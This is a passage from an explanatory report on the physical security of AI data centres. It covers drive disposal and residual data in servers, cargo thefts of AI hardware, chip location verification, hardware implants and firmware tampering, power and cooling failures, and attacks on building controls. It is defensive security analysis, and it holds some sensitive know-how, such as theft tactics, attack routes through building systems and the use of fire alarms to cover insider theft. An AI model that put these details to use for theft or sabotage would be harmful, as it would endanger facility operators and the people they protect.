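Destruction certificates cover only the drives that reached the shredder. To find any that went missing on the way, the operator has to compare the certificates with the list of drives removed from the racks. If one failed drive in 1,000 disappeared, this facility would lose one every two years. If it also replaced all its drives every five years, another 10,000 would leave service each year, and at the same rate it would lose ten of those.

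Dishonest technicians are harder to catch. A technician could report a healthy drive as broken, and with ten real failures a week, an eleventh would not stand out. A technician could also steal a drive and put its label on a dead one, whose electronic serial number nobody can check by plugging it in. The second person is therefore more useful when the drive is removed from the rack than when it is shredded.

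### What the cloud companies do

The three largest cloud companies all say that they sanitise drives before letting them go, but they describe different parts of the process.

| Operator | Drives that fail | Drives that retire | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Erases or destroys them before returning them to the manufacturer | Clears, purges or destroys them under NIST's guide | Depends on the method |
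| AWS | Publishes no separate rule | Uses techniques from NIST's guide and keeps customer media under its control until they are safe to release | Sends sanitised racks to hubs that test and repair parts |
| Google | Destroys drives that it can't verifiably wipe | Wipes them and verifies the result twice | Possible after wiping |

Microsoft says that it completely overwrites the data on a failed drive before the manufacturer gets it. A drive that no longer accepts commands can't be overwritten, so those drives are presumably destroyed. Microsoft's *Understand subprocessor offboarding* requires subcontractors to incinerate or shred all digital media that hold customer information when that information has to be destroyed. These rules are stricter than Microsoft's own because subcontractors can't choose to erase and reuse a drive, but looser because they allow shredding, which NIST now reserves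 for the least sensitive data.

AWS tracks the owner, location and status of its equipment in a central inventory, including during maintenance. AWS classes drives used for customer data as critical from installation to destruction. Amazon takes old racks apart at hubs in several regions, after sanitising all the storage in them.

A developer that rents servers from these companies depends on their procedures. It can encrypt the weights with its own key and destroy the key when it leaves. That protects the encrypted files, but not a readable copy that its software left on an unencrypted scratch drive.

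### What stays in a server or an accelerator

A retired accelerator is very unlikely to contain a model, because HBM loses its data without power. But the rest of the server has many small chips that keep their data when the power is off.

| Part | What may remain after the power goes off | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Local drives, including small start-up drives | Weights, temporary files, passwords | Purge or destroy them |
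| Baseboard management controller | Administrators' accounts, network addresses, logs | Reset it and reinstall its firmware |
| Main firmware chip | Settings, or malicious code | Reinstall verified firmware |
| Security chip | Keys that identify the server or unlock its drives | Erase the keys and remove the server from trusted lists |
| Network cards and switches | Configuration, and sometimes keys and a small operating system | Reset them and purge any storage |
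| Accelerator | Serial number, firmware, records of memory errors | Verify the firmware |

The baseboard management controller is a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators control a server remotely, even when the server is switched off. If it still contains a password that works elsewhere in the data centre, a buyer of the old server may learn how to get into servers still in use. Owners can ask manufacturers for a statement of volatility, which lists the parts that keep data. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend caution when comparing these statements because manufacturers describe the details differently.

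Altered firmware can also affect the next user. In 2019, the security company Eclypsium rented a whole server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the controller's firmware and returned the server. When the researchers rented the same machine again, IBM had removed a user account they had added, but the changed firmware was still there. IBM said it would reinstall the firmware between customers. An operator should do the same when it moves servers between projects or buys used ones.

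A faulty part returned to the manufacturer can still contain data. Chandramouli and Hibbard count a part as still under the owner's control if it goes to a maintenance company whose contract protects the data, but not if the owner exchanges it under warranty and won't get it back. The owner should therefore sanitise a part before exchanging it and, if that is impossible, may have to give up the replacement. Some server makers sell contracts that let customers keep failed drives and still get new ones, which is a cheap precaution for a developer with valuable weights.

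Returning a bare accelerator is therefore safer than returning a drive, but a manufacturer may ask for the whole tray, including its start-up drive and controller, or for a diagnostic file. NVIDIA's software can save the contents of GPU memory to a file after a crash, and an engineer who sends that file to the manufacturer may give away some of the model's weights, even though the returned hardware doesn't contain them.

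### When disposal fails

Morgan Stanley, the US bank, is the best-documented example of a large company losing control of old equipment. In 2016, it closed two data centres used by its wealth-management business. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the bank's brokerage arm had hired a moving and storage company to decommission thousands of drives and servers, although the company had no experience in destroying data. The movers sold thousands of devices to another company, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them.

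The bank found out in 2017, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma who had bought some of the drives online told it that he could read its data. It recovered some devices, but not the vast majority. In a separate programme to replace equipment in local offices, it lost track of 42 servers that may have held unencrypted customer data. The servers had an encryption feature, but the bank had left it off for years.

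The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, fined Morgan Stanley $60 million in 2020 after finding that the bank had not properly assessed the risks, supervised its contractors or kept an inventory of the data on its old devices. The SEC added a $35 million penalty in 2022 and said the failures had affected about 15 million customers. Six US states settled with the bank for another $6.5 million in 2023.

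None of this required a sophisticated attacker. If the bank had encrypted the drives and kept the keys elsewhere, the buyers could not have read the data. If it had compared serial numbers with the movers' records, it could have noticed the missing equipment much sooner. AI companies could make the same mistakes when they rush to clear a hall for new accelerators.

Several studies suggest that poor erasure is common among smaller owners too. Garfinkel and Shelat bought 158 used drives for *Remembrance of Data Passed* (2003), of which 129 worked. Their previous owners had properly sanitised only 12. The drives contained more than 5,000 credit card numbers. In 2019, Blancco and the data-recovery company Ontrack found sensitive data on 42 per cent of 159 drives bought on eBay. The same year, Josh Frantz of the security company Rapid7 bought 85 used computers, phones and storage devices, and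 found that the owners had properly erased two and encrypted three.

These studies don't show how often cloud companies fail to erase their drives, since the samples came mostly from ordinary second-hand sellers and exclude owners who destroy their drives. Connolly reports a more recent Blancco survey in which over 30 per cent of large companies said they had suffered a data leak in the previous year. A third of those leaks came from reused drives or devices that still held data. That would be about one company in ten, but Blancco sells a product that prevents such leaks.

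### Shredding or reuse

Owners destroy tens of millions of drives each year, according to Hatfield. Tech Newsday's *IEEE introduces Standard for Sanitizing Storage* (2023) cites an estimate of 90 per cent of drives from the Circular Drive Initiative, an industry group that promotes reuse. Hatfield and the initiative both have links to Seagate, which sells refurbished drives, but destruction does waste materials and parts. Shredding makes it much harder to recover a disk's rare-earth magnets and impossible to reuse working parts. Melting and incineration are more secure but need a lot of energy and can release hazardous materials.

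Suppose the facility with 50,000 drives could sell the 10,000 it retires each year for $500 each. Destroying them instead would give up $5 million a year in sales, plus the cost of destruction. If a leaked model would cost the developer $100 million, selling the drives would be worthwhile only if it carried less than a 5 per cent chance of a leak each year, or about one in 200,000 per drive. These figures are invented, and a developer might put the loss far higher.

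Individual drives can differ widely from the average, since only some are likely to hold a complete copy of the model. An operator can therefore purge and sell drives from a big storage pool, but keep using those from the servers that run the model and destroy them when they wear out. This fits NIST's advice, which allows highly sensitive drives to be purged if they stay inside the organisation but calls for destroying them if they leave.

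A drive needs to be erased even if it will be destroyed. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest using cryptographic erase before a drive travels to a sanitisation facility, so that anyone who steals it on the way gets nothing useful. Any fragments left by a shredder will then contain only encrypted data, which matters more than their size.

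## How are accelerators stolen or altered before they reach the building?

A new accelerator passes through factories, warehouses and trucks before it reaches a data centre. It is much easier to steal along the way than from behind the data centre's fences and locked doors, and thieves know this. An intelligence agency could also alter it in transit, and the operator's own staff would then carry it inside.

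New hardware contains no model weights, so cargo thieves who steal it get computing capacity but no models. The drives in used servers, however, may still hold a copy of a model.

### Cargo thefts in 2025 and 2026

Thieves have stolen more than $100 million worth of data-centre equipment in transit since June 2026, according to an NBC News investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. The total includes servers, memory, routers, cables and copper. NBC didn't mention GPUs by name. Tom's Hardware thinks some of the servers probably contained them, but the number of stolen accelerators is unknown.

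The table shows some of the largest cases. The two from 2025 come from *How cargo thieves are stealing millions of dollars in tech hardware* (Frankel, 2026), a Washington Post report. Those from June and July 2026 come from *Furti da milioni di dollari ai danni dei data center* (2026), an Italian summary of NBC's findings, and the last comes from *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas* (Brink, 2026).

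| Date and route | Load | Reported value | What happened | What turned up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Reno | Apple products and AMD chips | $15.5 million | A driver hitched up a parked trailer at night and left within 14 minutes | The empty trailer |
| September 2025, Salt Lake City to El Paso | 40 AI server racks and 108,230 memory modules | $31 million | A man posed as the truck driver | The empty trailer |
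| June 2026, California to Georgia | Server equipment | $13 million | A car rammed the escort | The empty trailer |
| June 2026, California to Texas | Parts for server racks | $10 million | An SUV disabled the escort's car, and someone apparently faked the location signal | Nothing |
| July 2026, Reno | Cables and cartridges | $38 million | People with false driving licences took the load | No reported recovery |
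| August 2026, Oakland to Fort Worth | NVIDIA hardware | $11.4 million | A truck collected the load on schedule and disappeared | No reported recovery |

According to Brink, the truck in the Oakland case had a food transport company's logo and made several long stops before investigators lost track of it in San Bernardino County. Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California* states as fact that the truck was posing as a food carrier, but the police have confirmed only that they are investigating a grand theft. They haven't confirmed the value or type of the goods or said whether anyone impersonated a carrier, and they have announced no arrests.

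The reports about rammed escorts are also hard to reconcile. In August 2026, WIRED described two attacks on shipments from Silicon Valley to Southern California, relying mainly on Gerardo Pachuca, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective who advises on cargo crime. TechSpot notes that WIRED couldn't verify the attacks independently, but two other people in the freight industry had heard about such attacks. Pachuca was also a source for NBC's two June cases, which may well be the same attacks, although the destinations differ.

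Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*, based on WIRED's reporting, says that neither truck has been found. NBC reports that one trailer was found the next day in a Stockton truck yard. Both could be true, because a trailer can be separated from the truck that pulls it. Nobody has reported finding the goods.

Police have had more success with smaller loads. In June 2026, the California Highway Patrol recovered eight pallets of network switches made for Meta, worth $550,000, according to TechSpot. That month, investigators near Chicago found two trailers containing copper wire and data-centre equipment. A subheading in Kundu's *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* puts their value at $2.3 million, but the loads described in the article add up to $1.3 million.

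Data from CargoNet, a cargo-theft database run by the insurance-data company Verisk, suggest that thieves are shifting towards more valuable loads in general. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026) counts 677 thefts in the US and Canada in the second quarter of 2026, 26 per cent fewer than a year earlier, but estimated losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million. These figures cover all cargo, including food and metals, so they don't measure how much AI hardware was stolen. But Verisk names business computing equipment as a priority target, and says that loads worth several million dollars often travel like any other dry freight.

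### Why a stolen server can sell for more than a new one

Stolen goods normally sell at a steep discount. Advanced AI servers are an exception because US export controls prevent NVIDIA from selling its best ones to China, where demand is high. Tom's Hardware reports that a DGX B300, an NVIDIA server with eight GPUs, costs about $550,000 in the US and more than $1.1 million in China, but gives no source for these prices. An academic quoted in ABC News' *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026) gives almost the same figures for a "chip". He presumably meant the whole server, since a single GPU costs far less.

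At these prices, a smuggler who buys a server and sells it in China makes about $550,000 before expenses. A thief pays nothing for the server, so even if the buyer demands half off because it is stolen, the thief still makes the full US price.

Older and smaller products have become more expensive too. Five-year-old A100 servers have tripled in price in China, according to Tom's Hardware. Traders told the Financial Times that the black-market price of NVIDIA's RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, had more than doubled there in the first half of 2026 (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy*).

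If the Oakland pallets had held only DGX B300 servers, $11.4 million would have bought about 20 of them, or 160 GPUs. That is far too few to train a frontier model, but a single server could hold the 2-terabyte model from the earlier examples. A truckload would therefore be useful to someone who had already stolen the weights and wanted to run them.

Rogelberg reports Verisk's view that the disruption from a theft can cost a company several times as much as the stolen goods. Even if an insurer pays for a missing rack, a developer who needs it to start a training run has to wait for a replacement.

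### Where the hardware goes

The destinations of most stolen loads are unknown. *LAPD recovers nearly $4 million in stolen freight* (Witkowski, 2025) reports that in April 2025, Los Angeles police found $2.7 million worth of stolen bitcoin-mining computers at the airport, where workers were about to load them onto a plane to Hong Kong. The case suggests that thieves have a way to export stolen computers, but mining computers aren't AI accelerators, and Hong Kong may not have been the shipment's final destination.

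Investigators suspect that much of the stolen AI hardware goes abroad. Some told WIRED that location signals from stolen components pointed overseas. Scott Cornell of TAPA Americas, an industry association for cargo security, estimates that six or seven out of ten stolen shipments of all kinds, not just AI hardware, leave the US. David Warrick of the monitoring company Overhaul says smugglers supply China, Russia and Iran. Both men have good contacts, but Overhaul sells protection against cargo theft.

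International Business Times UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* notes that nobody has publicly established where individual shipments ended up. The price difference makes China a plausible destination for restricted servers, but it explains less about the theft of copper wire and power equipment, which thieves can sell domestically.

### Checking the carrier

A shipper often hires a broker, who offers the load to trucking companies and chooses one with a valid federal registration and a good record. Some thieves break into such a company's email account and accept the load in its name. Others buy a respectable company, or just its registration number, and use its reputation. Pachuca told WIRED that both loads whose escorts were rammed went to carriers whose registration numbers had recently changed owners.

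Bloomberg Government's *Hackers Stealing Cargo Add Costs and Disruptions* (2025) describes research by the security company Proofpoint, which found hackers trying to install remote-access software on the computers of carriers and brokers. Thieves can also use a hacked account to see which loads are worth stealing. Verisk recorded 158 fictitious pickups in the second quarter of 2026, slightly fewer than the 165 a year earlier. Because other thefts fell, fictitious pickups rose from about 18 to 23 per cent of all incidents.

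Warehouses can scan drivers' licences and call the carrier on a number already on file. These checks would catch a careless impostor, but not a dishonest driver who works for the carrier. Verisk explains that a thief can also avoid any control that covers only the choice of carrier by changing the delivery address after pickup. A shipper should therefore treat a change of address like a new order and have a second person approve it.

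### Plain trailers, seals, trackers and escorts

Leaving the maker's name off a trailer helps against opportunists, but it doesn't hide the load from someone who has read the shipping documents. In September 2026, thieves in Fremont took two trailers, one with NVIDIA branding, that turned out to contain about 40,000 pounds of sand. But the trailer stolen in Reno in 2025 was plain white, and the thief went straight to it.

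Seals show whether someone has opened a trailer, but they hardly slow a thief down. At an Arizona truck stop in April 2026, thieves moved four pallets of technology into two vans in 11 minutes while the drivers were in the shop (Carrier Management, 2026). If one driver had stayed with the truck, he or she could have raised the alarm much earlier.

Trackers have a mixed record. The 2025 Reno thief dumped the trailer's tracker beside a motorway. The impostor in Salt Lake City agreed to let the shipper track his phone, but the signal stopped about an hour from El Paso. In one of the June 2026 thefts, the tracking app apparently showed false coordinates. SFist's *Alleged SoCal Tech Burglar Crew Charged With Stealing $22 Million* (2025) reports that police found radio jammers when they searched two brothers' home in 2022, and that prosecutors now accuse the brothers of leading a crew that stole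 up to $22 million in goods, including $7 million worth of NVIDIA chips.

But trackers have also led police to stolen loads. The one near Chicago kept transmitting after thieves changed the trailer's licence plate. In another case, a man admitted cutting a trailer's seal and throwing away a tracker, but police still found $4 million worth of Lenovo computers inside, according to KTLA's *Southern California man allegedly stole $4 million worth of computers*. Several hidden trackers are therefore better than one, especially if some are in the pallets, where they can stay with the cargo when thieves abandon the trailer, as they often do.

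Someone also has to monitor the signal. FreightCaviar's *Cargo Theft* describes how Overhaul noticed a truckload of computers leaving a yard hours before its scheduled departure and guided police to it in Compton. In Oakland, the victim went to the police 15 days after the pickup. The reports don't explain the delay, which was longer than the few days a truck needs to reach Fort Worth.

Escorts can witness a theft and call for help, but the attackers in the June cases had to stop only one escort car. The first escort included two off-duty police officers. A second escort car would make such an attack harder. Pachuca and two other freight-security specialists suspect that the truck drivers were involved.

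### Serial numbers and refusal of support

Manufacturers know the serial numbers of the accelerators they ship, so they can list the missing ones. After thieves stole a truckload of graphics cards in 2021, their maker, EVGA, warned that buyers could not register them for warranty, according to PC Gamer's *Yes, a literal truck heist over GPUs did just happen* (2021). Tom's Hardware describes a case in which two pallets of RTX 5090 cards disappeared from São Paulo's main airport, allegedly with help from three workers there. Investigators identified one card because the seller had photographed its serial number for an online advertisement.

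A register works only if buyers check it and care whether the hardware is listed. A data centre in Texas would probably avoid stolen GPUs because it needs warranties and security updates, but a buyer in China who knows the hardware is contraband doesn't expect support from NVIDIA. Reuters reported in July 2025 that small companies in Shenzhen had built a business repairing banned NVIDIA chips.

Manufacturers could make stolen chips stop working. NVIDIA has rejected this idea, arguing that hackers could use a built-in "kill switch" to disable everyone's chips. The objection is serious for a training cluster, where an attacker who gained control of the switch could stop thousands of accelerators at once.

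### Chips that can prove where they are

A GPS receiver in every accelerator would be of little use, since satellite signals are weak indoors and an owner could feed it false ones. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposed using the speed of light instead. In outline:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
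2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that never leaves it, and sends the signature back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre. If a server in Dallas sends a chip a request over fibre and gets a valid reply 4 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Someone could use a faster radio link, so the server should assume the speed of light in air, which raises the limit to 600 kilometres. Using several servers in different cities can narrow down the chip's location.

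The owner of a chip can delay its reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. Shanghai is about 9,900 kilometres from San Francisco, so a signal from a server in San Francisco to a chip in Shanghai and back would take at least 66 milliseconds at the speed of light, and at least 99 through fibre. If a valid reply arrived after 20 milliseconds, the chip could not be in Shanghai.

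In practice, cables rarely run straight and every router adds a delay. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the fibre-based distance estimate. The estimate can still distinguish the US from China, but not a legitimate warehouse in Oakland from a thief's garage in the same city.

A thief can also keep the chip offline. Its failure to respond to a location check may suggest a problem without revealing where it is. Someone who extracts the chip's signing key, as researchers did cheaply with Intel's processors, could put the key on a computer in the US and use it to answer location checks for a chip in China.

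Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built optional software that estimates a chip's location partly from these delays, starting with its Blackwell generation. The software can help a company track its own machines, but a smuggler would not install it.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips exported from the US. Under the original text, the requirement would start within 180 days of enactment. Exporters would also have to tell the government if they learned that a chip was somewhere it shouldn't be or that someone had tampered with it. The bill does not appear to have become law.

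The bill covers exports, so it would not directly apply to a server shipped from Oakland to Fort Worth. It could still help if manufacturers built the same feature into every chip to avoid making two versions. The feature might then reveal the rough location of a stolen server that later went online in China, but recovering the server would be a separate problem.

### Counterfeits, implants and changed firmware

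Someone with access to a shipment can also add to it or alter it. The simplest form of tampering is counterfeiting, where a seller passes off used or inferior parts as new. Counterfeiters usually want money, but their parts may fail early or lack security features.

Counterfeit equipment can get into sensitive networks. In 2024, a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling fake Cisco networking equipment, some of which ended up with the US military. In *The Fake Cisco* (2020), the Finnish security company F-Secure took apart two counterfeit switches. The counterfeiters had bypassed the check for genuine hardware, but F-Secure found no back door.

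An implant is an extra component that spies on a machine or lets an attacker control it. The best public evidence that governments use them comes from documents Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One document, published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014, describes NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, installing implants and sending it on. A photograph shows them opening a Cisco box.

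The evidence for the best-known allegation about servers is much weaker. In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on circuit boards made for Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. The technique is feasible, though. In 2019, the security researcher Monta Elkins used about $200 worth of equipment to add a chip to a Cisco firewall and gain control of it.

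Claims about accelerators are just as hard to check. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that they existed, and the regulator published no technical evidence. No one has publicly proven a case of an implant being planted in an AI accelerator or training server during delivery.

An attacker who alters a device's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it, leaves no extra part to find. Servers normally install firmware only if it has the manufacturer's digital signature. But in 2025 the security company Binarly found two flaws in Supermicro's management controllers that would let an attacker with administrator access get altered firmware past this check.

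A valid signature doesn't prove that an update is safe. In 2019, Kaspersky revealed that attackers had used the computer maker ASUS to distribute a malicious update signed with the company's own certificates.

### Inspecting a delivery

An operator that receives thousands of servers can't take them all apart, so it might open a random sample. If it inspects a fraction s of the delivery and k machines have been altered, its chance of including at least one of them is approximately:

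P = 1 − (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>

Inspecting a sample of servers is much better at catching a bad batch of parts than a single implant. Suppose a delivery has 1,000 servers, ten of them altered, and the operator inspects 100 at random. The chance of picking at least one altered server is about 65 per cent, and it rises to about 97 per cent with 300 inspections. If only one server is altered, inspecting 100 gives a 10 per cent chance of picking it. Sampling also works only if the inspector recognises the alteration.

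The operator is more likely to find altered machines if it inspects more of the most important ones, such as those that handle encryption keys, and more of any shipment that arrived late or with a broken seal. It should choose the sample itself after delivery, so that nobody can prepare clean servers for inspection.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing and visual inspection | Missing parts, broken seals, obvious additions | Small implants and changed firmware |
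| X-ray | Extra or different components under covers or inside a circuit board | Changed firmware, and small parts behind thick metal |
| Firmware check | Software that differs from the manufacturer's signed version | A passive device on a wire, or malicious code that the manufacturer signed |
| Device identity check | A swapped or counterfeit part with no valid key | An addition that leaves the original part in place |
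| Microscopy of an opened chip | Changes to the circuits | Very small changes, and changes in chips outside the sample |

To spot tampering in an X-ray of a board, an inspector needs an image of a trusted example for comparison. Not every difference is a sign of tampering, because manufacturers often change suppliers or move components for innocent reasons. AI servers are also difficult to X-ray because their accelerators sit under thick copper cooling plates. An inspector may have to remove the plates, which takes time and could damage the server.

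To check the identity of a server's parts, the operator needs a signed list of them from the manufacturer. When the server arrives, the operator verifies that each important chip has its factory-installed key and compares the results with the list. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (NIST, 2022) demonstrates this kind of check on computers from several manufacturers. Software can run it on every server in a delivery, so the operator doesn't have to rely on sampling. Attestation then extends the check to the firmware each device has loaded.

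An interposer like the ones used against memory encryption could pass all these tests, because it sits beside a genuine part and doesn't change the firmware. The operator would have to find it by eye or with an X-ray. Physical checks are therefore worth doing alongside digital ones, even though they are much more expensive.

Alterations inside the chip are the hardest to find. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared electron-microscope images of four real chips with design files that they had changed in 40 places. They found 37 of the changes and missed three, all on the most advanced chip, which was made with 28-nanometre technology. Current AI accelerators have far smaller and more numerous transistors. This kind of inspection also destroys the chip, so the operator cannot install a chip it has checked.

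## What can put a facility out of action, and what keeps it running?

Accelerators need a continuous supply of electricity and cooling. They stop within a fraction of a second if the power fails, and may run for about a minute without cooling. An attacker can therefore halt a training run without attacking the data hall itself, by targeting the substation, the pumps or the computers that control them. Accidents can do the same damage, and many of the same precautions protect against both.

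### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches an accelerator in several steps, mostly at lower and lower voltages:

1. A power line brings it to the site's substation, typically at more than 100,000 volts. Large transformers reduce this to between about 10,000 and 35,000 volts.
2. Smaller transformers next to the building reduce it to roughly 400 volts.
3. It passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over within milliseconds if the grid fails. They usually last a few minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start.
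4. Power supplies in the rack convert it to direct current at about 50 volts.
5. Converters on the server's circuit boards reduce it to about 1 volt for the chip.

Delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current. A rack that uses 130 kilowatts, typical of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, draws 2,600 amperes at 50 volts and needs thick copper bars to carry that current. NVIDIA plans to supply future racks with 800 volts, which would reduce the current to about 160 amperes.

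Large transformers are a weak point because they stand outdoors and manufacturers build them to order, so a replacement can take two years or more. A site with a spare transformer, or with two substations on separate lines, can lose one and keep working.

Operators install spare generators in case some fail to start. Suppose a site needs ten generators, and each has a 2 per cent chance of failing to start. If the site has exactly ten, at least one will fail in about 18 per cent of power cuts. Adding an eleventh reduces the chance of having fewer than ten working generators to about 2 per cent. These figures assume that the generators fail independently, but contaminated fuel, a flood or an order from the fire brigade could stop all of them at once.

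Some AI sites have no backup generators or UPS systems for their GPUs. Microsoft said in 2025 that the grid connection at its new AI data centre in Atlanta was reliable enough to leave them out, which saved money and construction time. This is sensible for training, which can resume from a checkpoint, but it makes the site more dependent on power lines and transformers outside its fence.

### From the chip to the outdoors

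Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through metal plates on top of the chips and carries the heat to a heat exchanger, which transfers it to the building's water. The water carries the heat to cooling towers or large fans outside, sometimes with the help of refrigeration machines called chillers. The coolant and water loops each have their own pumps.

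If a pump stops while the chips keep working, the water warms up quickly:

time = mass of water × specific heat × temperature rise ÷ power

Warming a kilogram of water by 1 °C takes about 4.19 kilojoules. A rack that releases 130 kW of heat into 100 kilograms of water warms it by 1 °C every 3.2 seconds, and by 20 °C in about 64 seconds. The real time margin is probably shorter, because the water next to the chips heats up first and the metal plates hold very little water.

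Accelerators slow down and then switch themselves off before they overheat badly, so a cooling failure usually causes downtime rather than hardware damage. A complete power cut is less dangerous to the chips than a cooling failure because they stop producing heat. The worst case is when batteries keep the servers running but not the cooling pumps, so operators of liquid-cooled racks need backup power for both.

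A facility can also store cold water. A site that gives off 100 megawatts (MW) of heat would take about seven minutes to warm a 1,000-tonne tank by 10 °C. That is long enough to restart a chiller or shut down the servers in an orderly way, but not to make repairs.

### Why training makes the power supply swing

Thousands of GPUs in a training run calculate in step, exchange results, then calculate again. Their power use drops while they wait for each other's data, and because they wait at the same time, the drops add up.

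Suppose a cluster has 100,000 GPUs that each use 1,000 watts while calculating and 400 watts while waiting. Its demand may fall and rise by 60 MW, about the average consumption of 50,000 US homes, every few seconds. A crash makes the whole load disappear at once. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on training with 16,384 GPUs, Meta said that instant changes on the order of tens of megawatts stretched the limits of the grid.

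Regular changes in load are worse than random ones. A power station's turbine and generator share a long shaft that twists slightly when the load changes. If the changes match the shaft's natural frequency, the twisting can build up and damage the shaft, just as small, well-timed pushes make a playground swing go higher.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI, NVIDIA and other organisations, compares ways to smooth power demand. Software can give the GPUs pointless extra work when their power use would otherwise drop. The GPUs themselves can keep their power use above a minimum and raise it gradually. Both methods waste electricity. Batteries or other energy storage waste much less, but the operator has to buy them and find space for them.

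NVIDIA's GB300 racks combine several of these methods. Their power supplies store 65 joules per GPU, enough to provide 1,000 watts for 65 milliseconds. NVIDIA claims the design lowers peak demand by up to 30 per cent. Longer swings in demand need larger batteries, such as the Tesla units xAI installed at its Memphis site.

Disturbances also travel from the grid to the data centres. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. The grid lost around 1,500 MW of demand, and its operators had to reduce generation to keep the voltage from rising too far.

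In *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports a warning that attackers could hijack cloud accounts and abuse the power spikes of AI training. They would need precise timing and control of a very large number of GPUs in one area. The attack would be much harder if the operator smoothed its power demand in hardware. A developer with a 100,000-GPU cluster already has that many GPUs working in step, so its job scheduler needs strong protection.

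### Breaking in through the building's controls

The operational technology (OT) that runs the pumps, circuit breakers and door locks often uses communication protocols designed for isolated equipment, and a device may carry out any command it receives without checking who sent it. An attacker with access to these systems could stop the cooling, cut power to a hall or unlock a door for an accomplice.

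Attackers are most likely to get in through a remote connection. Companies that make chillers and generators often monitor and repair them from their own offices, so dozens of outside firms may have some form of access to a data centre. In 2013, criminals stole about 40 million payment-card numbers from the US retailer Target after breaking into the computers of a refrigeration contractor that had an account on Target's network. They left the refrigeration alone, but the case shows how attackers can get into a company through a building contractor with much weaker defences.

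Operators have also left controls exposed. In 2022, the security company Cyble found more than 20,000 data-centre management systems that anyone could reach over the internet, some with the maker's default password. In 2023, researchers at Trellix found nine flaws in power-management products from CyberPower and Dataprobe, and showed that an attacker could use them to switch off connected servers. Both makers released fixes. In a 2021 attack on a German office building, the attackers erased the settings of most of the building's automation devices and locked the owner out of them, according to Limes Security, which helped the owner recover.

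None of these cases involved AI training, and nobody appears to have publicly documented an attack that halted a training run through the facility's cooling or power controls. However, such an attack could look like an ordinary fault, and operators have little reason to announce that they were attacked.

Operators can reduce the risk by putting OT on its own network, with a separate section for each major system so that a break-in through the cameras doesn't reach the pumps. Staff who only need temperature and power readings can get them through a data diode, a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A contractor who has to change settings can connect through a single guarded computer that requires two-factor authentication, records the session and closes the connection when the job ends.

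Some protection should work without any network. A simple thermal switch can turn off a rack when it gets too hot, whatever the control software reports. Staff should also practise running the pumps and breakers by hand.

Completely separating the building's controls from the training software conflicts with smoothing the power supply, because batteries and chillers can respond better if the controls receive a signal before a training job starts or pauses. A one-way link that carries only a forecast of demand would provide most of the benefit without letting anyone on the training network send commands to a pump.

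### Doors that have to open in a fire

Building codes generally require that people can leave a burning building without a key or a badge. A door with a lock on the outside and a mechanical handle on the inside can meet this requirement and still keep outsiders out during a power cut. Magnetic locks are riskier because they need power to stay shut. They release when the power fails or the fire alarm sounds, and for a while people may be able to walk through in both directions.

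A false alarm could help a thief who is already inside. Everyone leaves at once, possibly without the usual metal screening, and the guards are busy. An operator can put the assembly point inside the outer fence, search people before they go home, watch every emergency exit with a camera and check the racks before work resumes. US codes also permit a 15-second delay on some exit doors, but the delay has to end as soon as the fire alarm sounds, so it slows a thief only when that alarm is off.

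Putting out a fire can also cause damage. Many data halls have systems that flood the room with gas, which stops most fires without wetting the servers. In 2016, a test of such a system at ING Bank's data centre in Bucharest was so loud that it damaged dozens of hard drives and interrupted card payments for about ten hours. Gas also works poorly on lithium-ion batteries, because a burning cell heats nearby cells and can reignite, so firefighters need a lot of water to cool the batteries.

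### Three fires

On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving UPS batteries out of a fifth-floor room that also held servers. Police later concluded that the workers hadn't cut all power to the batteries first. The batteries were more than ten years old and out of warranty. The fire burned for about 22 hours and destroyed 384 batteries and 96 government systems.

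The fire knocked out 709 systems in all, including those 96, according to the government's revised count. The outage affected postal and identity services. The worst permanent loss was the G-Drive, where civil servants stored their work files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup outside the building. Officials attributed this to its size, although eight of the 122-terabyte drives described earlier could have held all of it.

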